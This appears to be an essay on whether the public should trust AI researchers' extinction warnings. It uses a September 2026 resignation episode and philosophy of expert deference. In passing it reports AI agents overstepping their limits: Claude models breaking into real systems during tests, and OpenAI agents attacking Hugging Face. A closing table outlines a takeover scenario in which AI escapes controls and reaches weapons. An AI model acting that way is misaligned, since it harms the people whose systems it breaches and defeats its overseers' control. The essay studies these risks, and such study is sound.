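# On what authority should AI researchers ask the public to accept risk claims?

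## The warnings of September 2026 and what they asked the public to believe

For years, some of the researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI) have told the public that it could do great harm, in the worst case by killing everyone. A risk claim is a public statement about harm that AI has caused or might cause. Most people who hear one cannot check it, because they have never trained a large AI model, they cannot see inside the companies that do, and the gravest harms have not occurred. Whether they should accept the claim therefore depends a good deal on whether they have grounds to trust the person making it.

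In September 2026 a very large audience faced that choice at once. The episode began with one resignation. Within a few days, the people involved made several quite different claims, sometimes in the same post.

### The resignation and the replies

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns by predicting text. In seven posts, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far outstrips human abilities. Coxon wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. The thread had more than 150 million views within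 two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026).

Evan Hubinger replied the same evening. He was not resigning, and he leads alignment science at Anthropic, where he researches how to get AI systems to behave as people intend. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he said that Coxon was correct, that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, then called Coxon's view common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, confirmed that many researchers held it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded. He said he did not know how likely he thought literal extinction was, though he found the pace of development "frankly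 terrifying".

The heads of the companies followed. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, quickly said they agreed, according to *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as 'negative' forces* (The New Indian Express, 2026). *I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), quotes Amodei as saying of his former employee, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

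Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had been pressing the matter since before the resignation, and on 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. When Coxon's posts spread, Sanders stressed that the warning came from inside the field. "The very people building this technology admit" the danger, he said in remarks that Common Dreams reported on 9 September. He also called a private briefing for senators on 16 September with what he described as "some of the leading experts in the world". Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, lists the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher. None of the large AI companies was on the programme. By December Sanders was also arguing, as paraphrased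 in TMZ's *Bernie Sanders Warns A.I. Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026), that the possibility is too serious to ignore even if the experts prove mistaken.

President Donald Trump dismissed the warnings three times in five days. When asked on 10 September about concerns that AI could lead to human extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any". He was concerned about losing the AI race to China, which he thought the United States led by about a year (Constantin, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, 2026). On 13 September, in Ireland, he told reporters that "negative" forces were "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day he wrote on his own network, Truth Social, that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a "HOAX" (Reuters, in Geo News, *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'*,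 2026).

Many on the American left shared the disbelief of the president's side. They regarded the alarm as "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates the power of AI and so helps the companies selling it. Leigh Phillips describes and rejects this view in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026).

### Four kinds of risk claim

People who argued that month about whether to believe Coxon were often arguing about different statements. Someone warning about a risk may report an incident, describe a mechanism or trend, give a probability, or recommend a policy, and a listener can sensibly accept some of these claims while doubting the rest.

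Incident reports are the most ordinary of the four. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems on three occasions, during tests that were mistakenly left connected to the internet. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that the company later changed its explanation of these same events. At first Anthropic attributed the break-ins to failures of operations more than failures of alignment. In September, after finding a fourth, it stressed the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security firm Trail of Bits, said the recent problems across the industry "have generally been security incidents", which his profession has long experience of handling. Someone can therefore accept everything in the incident reports and still not share Coxon's fear.

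That fear depends on a claim about how fast AI is advancing, which Amodei states most fully. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems have become good at helping to build their successors. He thinks this process, called recursive self-improvement, could exceed people's ability to understand and control the results if it is left unchecked. He connects it to the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That attack did little damage, but he argues that a group of agents with "a similar level of *misalignment*" and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. His inference assumes that abilities will keep rising and that the tendency to misbehave will not fall as they do, and access to the logs of the July attack would not settle either assumption.

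Hubinger's figure is a claim of the third kind, a probability, but it is less definite than the headlines suggested. "More than 10%" gives a minimum but no maximum, so it could mean 11% or 60%. It covers the next decade, to about 2036, whereas Coxon wrote of the end of this decade. The post does not explain how Hubinger arrived at the figure. Hinton told the BBC that week that 10% within a decade was "not unreasonable", which is a weaker claim than saying the chance is 10%.

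Other forecasts from the same days included no probability. Amodei's "worry" was that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents "could be capable" of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. If no such botnet has appeared by September 2027, that will not prove Amodei wrong, because he said only that the capability might exist. Such a forecast can frighten people as much as one with a probability, but it is much harder to hold the speaker to it.

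The recommendations differed more than the fears behind them. Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that democratic governments seek some coordination with authoritarian ones. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Coxon thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. The bill that Sanders and Casar announced goes further than either proposal. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, it would permanently ban superintelligence and stop advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules.

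Even if everyone agreed on the probability of disaster, that would not be enough to determine the right choice among these. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. If he is right about the cures, slowing down will mean that some people die who would otherwise have been cured. Deciding how many such deaths to accept for a given reduction in the risk of extinction is a value judgment, and an alignment researcher is not obviously better qualified to make it than a nurse.

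Strictly speaking, Coxon's most quoted sentence reports what the people building AI believe, not what AI will do. He backed it with something he had witnessed, writing that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and "express fear privately". That makes the sentence closest to an incident report, and a fairly well supported one, since Hubinger, Wang and Turner confirmed it under their own names. But it establishes a fact about researchers. To draw a conclusion about AI from it, the listener must also accept that these people's fears are a good guide to the danger. Much of the coverage skipped that premise. The headline above Forlini's commentary in *Fortune* attributed to Coxon the claim that AI "could kill us all by 2030". He plainly does think the danger is real, since he wrote that no other human activity poses as much, but the date was part of what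 he said about the beliefs of others.

Forlini complained that Coxon offered no proof, such as screenshots, emails or an example of a leader disregarding a warning sign. This is a good objection to his charge that neither company "is acting responsibly", because documents could support an accusation about conduct. It has less force against his other claims. Colleagues had already corroborated what he said about their beliefs, and no screenshot could show that the chance of extinction is one in ten. Forlini also faulted him for suggesting no new legislation. He had not proposed a bill, but her criticism leaves out the temporary ban he had suggested.

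The same mismatch can arise with any reason for believing a speaker. Coxon's three years inside the companies are a strong reason to believe him about what colleagues say in private, and some reason to believe him about how fast the models are improving. They less clearly support a probability of extinction, which also depends on what governments, rival companies and armies do. An outside investigator who reads the logs can confirm that an attack took place, but not what models will do in 2035. Someone whose past forecasts have mostly come true deserves a hearing on the next one, but that record gives them no particular authority on how to weigh possible cures against the risk of catastrophe.

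### Believing someone and letting them decide

The word "authority" has two meanings here, and people repeatedly had one kind without the other that September. Epistemic authority is standing to be believed on a question because one is more likely than the listener to be right about it. Decision authority is standing to settle what will be done, as a legislature or a court has. As president, Trump has a great deal of decision authority over federal AI policy, but this doesn't make his statement that the dangers "won't happen" any more likely to be true. Hubinger may well know more about AI alignment than anyone in Congress, but he has no more right than any other citizen to determine what Congress does about it.

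Company heads who warn of a danger are also offering to manage it, so it is easy to confuse accepting the warning with accepting the offer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, separates the two. Karpf, a long-standing critic of technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse. He then asks who should set the pace, and answers that people should take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power". Some of the alarmed insiders say something similar. Coxon called the race a gamble "that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (an office chat program), and Amodei accepts that society must have a say in how the technology is used.

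Sanders argued in December that the danger deserves action even if the experts are wrong. This argument relies less on the researchers' epistemic authority, but it still requires some. A senator can vote for a precaution while thinking the disaster unlikely, just as a householder insures against a fire that will probably never happen. But if the researchers had no standing to be believed at all, there would be no reason to put extinction by AI ahead of any other catastrophe that someone can imagine, and nobody can take precautions against all of those.

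So the lawmaker, like the voter, depends on what other people know. Sanders acknowledged this in *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026), his essay of 3 September on the OpenAI agents. He began by quoting messages the agents had sent one another, then wrote, "I am not a computer scientist, but here is what I have been told", before explaining what had happened. Investigators had found the messages, Sanders heard about them, and he told his readers. Hardly any of those readers could inspect the logs themselves.

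The philosopher John Hardwig argued in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that it is not irrational to rely on other people's evidence. On his view, if person A has good reasons to believe that person B has good reasons to believe something, then A has good reasons to believe it too, even though A doesn't have B's evidence and might not understand it. His best-known example is a physics paper with 99 authors, which reported an experiment that none of them had the time or the range of skills to do alone. Each author had to take much of the result on trust. If knowledge required checking everything personally, nobody, including the physicists, would know what the experiment had found. Hardwig concluded that people who insist on thinking everything through for themselves end up with worse beliefs than people who rely on those better placed to know.

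However, the argument requires A to have good reasons for thinking that B has good reasons, and Hardwig's formula does not specify where A can get them when B is an AI researcher warning of extinction. There are six main candidates. The researchers may have technical expertise from building and studying the systems. Many of them may agree. They may have nothing to gain from being believed. People outside the companies may have verified their claims. They may have a record of correct predictions. And they may have democratic standing, because they speak for, or answer to, the people who would bear the harm. Coxon's posts draw on the first three. He mentioned his years of pretraining research, said that the people building AI shared his fear, and denied that any of it was "a marketing stunt".

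## Deference: when is it reasonable to believe what one cannot check?

Suppose someone read Hubinger's post in September and came to believe that AI has at least a one in ten chance of killing everyone within a decade, with no way to test that figure. That reader was deferring, which means believing something because a particular person or institution says it, without having checked the reasons. Hardwig argued that deference can be rational. But most readers already had some view of their own, if only that predictions of doom usually come to nothing, and philosophers disagree about what a reader should do with that view after hearing from an expert.

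### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, held that an authority's word should replace the listener's own reasons, a view called the pre-emption thesis. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes his argument at length. It starts from a listener who knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than she does over some range of questions. She could work out her own answer each time and give the authority's answer some extra weight. She will then be wrong only as often as the authority when this leads her to accept its answer, but as often as she was before when she still overrules it. So she does best if she never overrules it.

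To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that on yes-or-no questions the authority is right 80% of the time and the listener 60%, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 44% of questions, and the authority will be right in nearly three-quarters of those disagreements. A listener who always follows the authority is right 80% of the time. If she overrules it in a quarter of the disagreements, without knowing which ones it got wrong, she is right 75% of the time.

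Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extends Raz's thesis about political authority to belief. On her account, someone who defers to an authority still remembers her other reasons but stops counting them, much as a driver at a red light does not weigh the law against being in a hurry. Her new reason is also independent of content, so if the authority had believed the opposite, she would have had reason to believe the opposite. Her deference is justified by her own careful judgment that she will do better by believing the authority than by trying to work the matter out herself. Zagzebski supports Raz's argument with experiments in which subjects guess whether a red or a green light will flash next. If green comes up 75% of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on only three-quarters of the trials and are right about 62% of the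 time.

Lackey thinks experts are advisers, and what they say is evidence to weigh along with everything else the listener knows. Her model is the expert witness, whose testimony no judge tells jurors to substitute for their other reasons. If it did replace those reasons, there would be little point in having jurors.

Lackey's main objection to pre-emption concerns experts who say something outrageous. She imagines a churchgoer who regards her pastor as an authority on morals and hears from him that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her own reasons, she ought to believe him, whatever she knows about actual men and women. Zagzebski had anticipated this kind of case with a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and answered that the patient can stop regarding the physician as an authority. Lackey replies that the patient can decide this only by weighing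 the prescription against what else she knows, which pre-emption rules out. Lackey also denies that Raz's argument supports following an authority every time. Somebody who follows it except when its claim is highly doubtful would do better. In the numerical example, the listener lost accuracy because she overruled the authority without special insight. She would have gained accuracy if she had overruled it only when she knew it was wrong.

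In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends a narrower form of pre-emption. He argues that an expert has normally already considered the layperson's evidence, and more skillfully. A layperson who adds that evidence to the expert's verdict counts it twice, or gives weight to something the expert had good reason to ignore. However, this applies only to reasons that belong to the expert's own field. The patient may still use her knowledge that doctors do not prescribe thousands of pills an hour, because this is evidence about what other experts think. She may also reject a physicist's theory because it contradicts itself, since logic does not belong specifically to physics. Grundmann accepts the awkward consequence that, in an isolated community with one physician and no other medical news, it could be rational to believe that one should take the 4,000 pills.

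He thinks this is tolerable because experts sometimes say things that sound absurd but are true. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show that it isn't there, then offers the chance to switch. About 85% of people stay with their first choice, though switching raises the chance of winning from one-third to two-thirds. So a strong feeling that an expert must be wrong is poor evidence that they are.

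On Grundmann's account, the fact that extinction by AI sounds absurd to many people does not by itself give them a reason to reject it. Nor does the account require anyone to adopt Hubinger's figure. Grundmann limits pre-emption to cases in which the listener has no reason to think that she holds relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert has relied on reasons from outside the field, or that the same evidence permits more than one rational answer. A forecast of extinction depends partly on politics and war, and two sensible people could read the same logs and reach different numbers. A statement about how developers train a model meets these conditions far better.

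Lackey also thinks an expert has to be able to answer questions about the grounds for a judgment. In one of her examples, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying entirely on a colleague's word without seeing the scans. The diagnosis is correct, and Lackey allows that the oncologist knows it, but she thinks the oncologist should not have asserted it flatly without being able to explain the grounds for it. A bare figure like Hubinger's gives readers no reasoning to question, however good the grounds for it may be. Researchers who want the public to weigh their claims need to provide their reasoning too.

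### Choosing between rival experts

Whichever account is right, the listener still has to know whom to believe, and people with good credentials disagree about how dangerous AI is. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two rival experts. He means someone with no opinions about the subject, or too little confidence in them to judge the dispute. He compares this person to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman looks for similar checks on intellectual experts and finds five kinds of evidence.

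The novice can listen to the experts' arguments but will be unable to tell whether many of the statements in them are true, so the arguments can hardly justify the conclusion directly. They may still justify it indirectly, by giving the novice evidence about the experts themselves. If one expert answers every point the other makes, while the other never manages to answer, the novice has some reason to think that the first knows more. Goldman warns that this inference is delicate, because a practised debater or a well-coached witness can give the same impression.

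The novice can also ask how many other experts agree with each side, and how third parties rate the two rivals, for example through degrees and professional posts. Evidence of the experts' interests and biases may be easier to get. The last of the five sources of evidence is the experts' track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence a novice has. A novice can check some of an expert's answers without understanding the field, because a statement that is esoteric now may be easy for anyone to check later. In 2001 only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right evidently knows something about the field.

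This procedure cannot confirm a prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to check it. A novice can only check the smaller predictions that the same people make in the meantime.

Anderson (2011) is more optimistic than Goldman. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, she argues that citizens can decide what to believe by deciding whom to believe, and that a high-school education and access to the web are enough to do this. She ranks expertise in eight levels, from laypeople, through scientists trained in other fields, to active researchers and then leaders of the field, such as Nobel laureates. She says citizens should also look for signs of dishonesty, including conflicts of interest and misleading use of data, and ask whether the expert is accountable to other researchers. Refusing to share data counts against an expert, as does taking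 a claim to the press before putting it to colleagues.

Another bad sign is what Anderson calls dialogic irrationality. In her example, a man who denies evolution says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series of them leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. The man then repeats his claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that he has not answered the palaeontologist.

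Finally, the citizen should find out whether trustworthy experts have reached a consensus. Anderson tests this on climate change, starting from the Wikipedia article, the first lasting result of a web search for "global warming". From there a reader could quickly reach a survey of research papers, of which 75% endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. She advises laypeople to suspend judgment where no consensus exists.

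She does not claim that most citizens do this well. She thinks Americans are able to do it but often are not disposed to, because of irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and a tendency to distrust experts whose findings are inconvenient for their values. In *No Trespassing!*, Levy (2024) agrees that Goldman's and Anderson's criteria identify reliable experts, but he argues that it takes an expert to apply them in the cases where people most need them.

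Credentials can mislead. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, would rank near the top of Anderson's ladder, yet he became an ally of the campaigners who manufactured doubt about climate science. Agreement among experts counts for less if they are merely copying one another, but all scientists rely on colleagues to some extent, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much reliance is normal in a given field. In a long public dispute, both sides usually have professors, reply fluently and accuse each other of bias. Levy concludes that people use the criteria mainly to extend trust they already have, which leads them to more good sources or more bad ones, depending on which they trusted to begin with.

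The argument over AI extinction shares several features with the disputes he describes. There are distinguished people on both sides, and each side can point to the other's motives. But the objection has less force against claims that are easier to check. When Anthropic changed its explanation of the break-ins by its models, anybody could see that the two accounts differed, though it might take a good deal of expertise to judge whether the second was more accurate.

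### How far a warning should move a listener

If a warning is evidence, the listener needs some idea of how strong it is. Goldman treats an expert's belief as he would any other evidence, by asking how probable it would be if the claim were true and how probable if it were false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. Write *H* for the claim that a danger is real and *W* for the event that a certain researcher warns of it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then gives:

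$$\frac{P(H \mid W)}{P(\text{not } H \mid W)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(W \mid H)}{P(W \mid \text{not } H)}$$

In words, the odds after the warning equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a listener initially gives the danger a 2% probability, or odds of 1 to 49. She thinks this researcher would issue a warning in 80% of the cases where such a danger was real and in 20% of the cases where it was not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 80/20, or 4. A warning raises her odds to 4 to 49, which is a probability of 4/53, or about 7.5%.

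In 1,000 situations like this one, the danger would be real in 20, and the researcher would warn in 16 of those. The researcher would also warn in 196 of the 980 situations where the danger is not real. Only 16 of the 212 warnings would be correct, even though the researcher is a fairly good judge, because real dangers of this kind are rare.

Two people can therefore hear the same warning, trust the speaker equally, and still reasonably disagree widely about how likely the claim is to be true. If the researcher is four times as likely to give the warning when the claim is true as when it is false, a listener who began at 0.1% moves to about 0.4%, while one who began at 20% moves to 50%. If the same researcher had looked into the matter and issued no warning, that would also have been evidence, and a listener who began at 2% should have dropped to about 0.5%.

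A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker would have been less likely to give it had there been no danger. If a researcher would have been just as frightened by a harmless technology, her warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the listener's estimate of the danger, however sincere it is. A stake in being believed can also push the ratio towards 1, and a second warning adds less evidence if the second speaker is largely repeating the first.

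The weak point is the source of the 80% and the 20%. A listener can check a weather forecaster's rain warnings against hundreds of days, but there is no similar record of AI catastrophes and near misses from which to calculate these figures. They are estimates of how well a person can tell a real danger from an imaginary one, and a listener can use Goldman's five kinds of evidence to make them. The definition of the danger also matters, because Hubinger's claim was itself a probability, and a 10% risk can be real even if the disaster never happens.

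The starting figure is also open to dispute, and the two accounts of deference treat it differently. On Lackey's account, the 2% is part of what the listener knows and belongs in the calculation. On Grundmann's, whether it belongs depends on what it is based on. If it is a hunch about how neural networks behave, the listener should leave it out, because an expert in neural networks has already considered the matter better than she has. But it may be based on the observation that people have often predicted the end of the world and have so far always been wrong. That evidence comes from outside computer science, and an AI researcher is not especially well placed to overrule it.

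### Offering arguments instead of asking for trust

All this assumes that researchers want people to take their word for something. Perhaps they should instead publish their arguments and let people judge them on their merits. It would then matter much less who the researchers were or what they stood to gain. They would be treating members of the public as capable of reasoning, and giving them something they can examine and criticize, which a bare probability does not provide. If people could judge the arguments well, they also would not have to choose between rival experts.

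Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, compares three ways of approaching a public controversy. A person can adopt the view of most experts, suspend judgment at once, or study the arguments and decide for herself. Huemer argues that the third is never the best option in ordinary cases if the aim is to believe truths and avoid errors, although university textbooks generally recommend it.

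If the experts have reached a consensus, someone who studies the arguments herself may come to agree with them, but her belief is then no more accurate than if she had simply trusted them. If she disagrees, she is probably wrong, since they know more and have spent longer on the question. If she ends up undecided, she misses a truth she could have had by trusting them. If there is no consensus, she may also end up undecided, as she could have been without studying the arguments. If she does form a firm view, she has little reason to trust it, because people with more knowledge and time could not settle the question.

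Huemer adds a puzzle for those who teach students to think for themselves. Suppose an undergraduate who has passed a critical thinking course studies a hard problem about the nature of morality and reports an answer. Few professors would adopt that answer on the student's word. But if critical thinking is not reliable enough for the professor to trust the student's answer, it is hard to see why the student should trust it.

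A natural compromise, roughly what Lackey proposes, is to weigh the experts' opinions together with one's own reading of the arguments. Huemer replies that one's own impression should then count for less than a single typical expert's, and that people are tempted to give it far more weight. He allows that an outsider may do better alone if bias has kept many experts from seriously examining a question that is not very difficult. Some critics of the AI companies would say that the companies' staff are biased in this way, but these critics would also need grounds for thinking that they themselves are less biased and that the question is easy.

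Huemer's argument is strong against confident amateurs, but it helps researchers who issue warnings less than it may seem to. Where experts disagree, he recommends suspending judgment, which means neither siding with the more alarmed experts nor treating the danger as zero. A legislator who has suspended judgment about extinction still has to vote on a bill, and needs a rough idea of the odds to do so. Deferring also takes some independent thought, since someone has to work out who the experts are and whether they agree.

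Researchers who would rather offer only arguments still have to ask for some deference, though less of it, because almost any argument about AI risk includes premises that the audience cannot check, such as what an agent did during a test or how quickly a company's unreleased models are improving. Listeners can judge whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but they have to take many of the premises on trust.

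In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes working through the arguments as a non-expert. Jacob Tsimerman, a recent Fields Medallist who had announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, invited Gowers to advise his new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers accepted because he did not know how worried he ought to be.

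In the post, published on 16 October, he describes the debate as layers of argument. The bottom layer contains the arguments that occur to people when they first consider the subject. Above it are the standard replies, then the replies to those replies, and so on. In January 2025 he spent three hours discussing extinction with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, and argued mainly that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now thinks he offered little beyond the bottom layer. He hopes that readers who dismiss the danger for such reasons will at least find out what the replies are, but says that he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

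Gowers is one of the most accomplished mathematicians alive, so his uncertainty suggests that ordinary readers could not settle the matter by studying it. He admits that he had resisted thinking about extinction partly because he feared it would bring moral responsibilities he would rather avoid, which is the sort of bias Huemer expects in people who judge for themselves. But when he noticed that many very intelligent people were more worried than he was, he took this as a reason to look harder at the question rather than simply adopt their view. In this modest kind of deference, other people's beliefs influence what a person investigates without dictating the conclusion. Researchers could ask for it with much less authority than they would need to ask the public to accept their probabilities.

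There is a little evidence about what happens when a larger group hears the arguments. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of identical anonymous surveys taken before and after the event. In the main question, respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

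About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (54) did not change their answer, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The effect depended heavily on how much respondents already knew.

| Prior familiarity with the topic | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
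|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing about the topic before. Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and rose most among those with little prior familiarity.

The audience was unusual. People had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and even before the talk their median answer was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in a 2023 survey. That survey, however, did not ask researchers to assume that companies would be unimpeded. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The 20% of experts who became less worried were two people. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the small groups, and note that some people may have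 felt pressure to give higher answers after hearing the case for alarm.

They take the rise in confidence as a sign that people had really changed their minds. That may be right, but newcomers who hear a skilled advocate for an hour would probably become more confident whether or not the advocate was correct. Kestin's questions made the event less one-sided, but Soares was still the only guest. A better test would be to give a similar audience an hour with an equally able speaker who thinks the danger is small. If those listeners moved just as far in the other direction, the change at Harvard would be very little evidence about AI, because persuasive speaking would explain it.

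## Technical expertise: does building AI make someone an expert on its dangers?

In September Bernie Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* that when the experts are warning of extinction, a person would have to be a "moron" not to listen. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, cites the remark as a sign of how badly politicians and the media handle such warnings. Sanders was relying on the most obvious reason to believe AI researchers, that they build the systems they are warning about. But building a technology doesn't necessarily make someone an expert on its dangers. Someone can design car engines for a lifetime without learning how many people will die on the roads, because that also depends on drivers, junctions and drink-driving laws.

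### Doing the work and discussing it

The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, argue that scientists' advice deserves special weight because scientists have relevant experience, even though they often disagree and have no guaranteed access to the truth. Collins and Evans distinguish two levels of expertise. People with contributory expertise know enough to contribute to a field. People with interactional expertise know enough to hold an interesting conversation with those who do the work, but could not do it themselves. Collins himself is the standard example of interactional expertise. According to a review in American Scientist, he studied gravitational-wave physicists until he could discuss their subject well enough to pass for an expert, though he could not perform the experiments or work through the mathematics.

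In these terms, Coxon has contributory expertise in pretraining and Hubinger has it in alignment. A reporter who has covered the AI companies for years may have interactional expertise in both. Most people who read the posts in September had neither kind.

Contributory expertise is narrow. Collins and Evans call the scientists whose experiments or theories bear directly on a dispute its core-set, which they say often has only about a dozen members. In that dispute, they count all other scientists as ordinary citizens, whatever their degrees. They also think people outside the core-set tend to be too certain. Its members keep hearing objections from one another and so make up their minds slowly, while scientists in neighbouring fields hear a simplified account and reach firm conclusions sooner. An AI researcher who has read a little about engineered viruses could easily be more confident about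 them than a virologist is.

However, people can have contributory expertise without any qualifications. After fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, government scientists had to decide what to do about the sheep. The local farmers knew how the sheep grazed and how rainwater moved across the land, and they had farmed beside the Sellafield nuclear plant for decades. The scientists were reluctant to take the farmers' advice. Collins and Evans say that the farmers were experts who lacked certificates.

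They also separate the farmers' knowledge from their rights. Suppose London financiers had bought the farms just before the disaster and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would then have had the owners' right to a say in what happened to the sheep, but the farmers would still have been the ones who understood them. Epistemic authority and decision authority over AI can likewise belong to different people.

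### Judging matters outside one's field

The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace. He later announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat serious diseases and cure the common cold. When medical researchers tested this and found that it was false, Pauling accused them of fraud. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) uses him as an example of someone competent in one field who passes judgment in another where he lacks competence. Ballantyne defines an expert as someone who has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence, while a trespasser lacks one or both. Ball accuses Geoffrey Hinton of something similar, saying that his claims about AI and consciousness leave cognitive scientists "with their heads in their hands".

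Trespassing is harder to notice on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which belong to several fields at once. Finding out what killed the dinosaurs, for example, requires evidence from palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. An expert in just one of these who confidently announces the answer is trespassing on the other three, even though the question falls partly within her own field.

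Ballantyne considers three excuses that a trespasser might offer. She might say that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, that her own evidence already settles the matter, or that her skills transfer to the new subject. The third is probably the most tempting for a successful scientist, and skills do sometimes transfer. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target. When the experimenters changed its depth, boys who had already heard an explanation of how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it than boys who hadn't. But Ballantyne concludes from the wider research that skills often fail to transfer between fields and that people often don't notice when this happens. Even when skills do transfer, the newcomer still lacks the other field's evidence.

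Ballantyne thinks it can still be quite reasonable for researchers to investigate a question in someone else's field, as long as they don't form a confident opinion too early. The philosopher Al Mele did this well when neuroscientists and psychologists said they had shown free will to be an illusion. He learned enough of their science to assess the claim. An expert who doesn't have time to do that can answer only the part of the question that falls within her own field.

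### The five steps of an extinction claim

Whether AI will kill everyone is clearly a hybridized question. In the scenario alignment researchers usually have in mind, an AI system escapes human control, and at least five things have to go wrong.

| Step | What would have to happen | Who knows most about it | What a machine-learning researcher knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Developers build AI with the abilities needed to overpower humanity | Machine-learning researchers, with biologists and military specialists on what "overpower" requires | A great deal about how fast models are improving, much less about what it takes to kill everyone |
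| Goals | The AI pursues something incompatible with human survival | Alignment researchers | A great deal if she works on alignment, otherwise perhaps little |
| Security | It gets past the controls on it and reaches weapons or vital systems | Computer security and biosecurity specialists | Often enough to discuss it, seldom enough to do the work |
| Human response | People do not notice or stop it in time | Emergency planners, epidemiologists, military officers | About as much as other educated people |
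| Politics | Governments fail to prevent or contain the disaster together | Political scientists, diplomats, officials | About as much as other educated people, apart from how her own company behaves |

If each step is necessary, the probability of extinction by this route is

$$P(\text{extinction}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5$$

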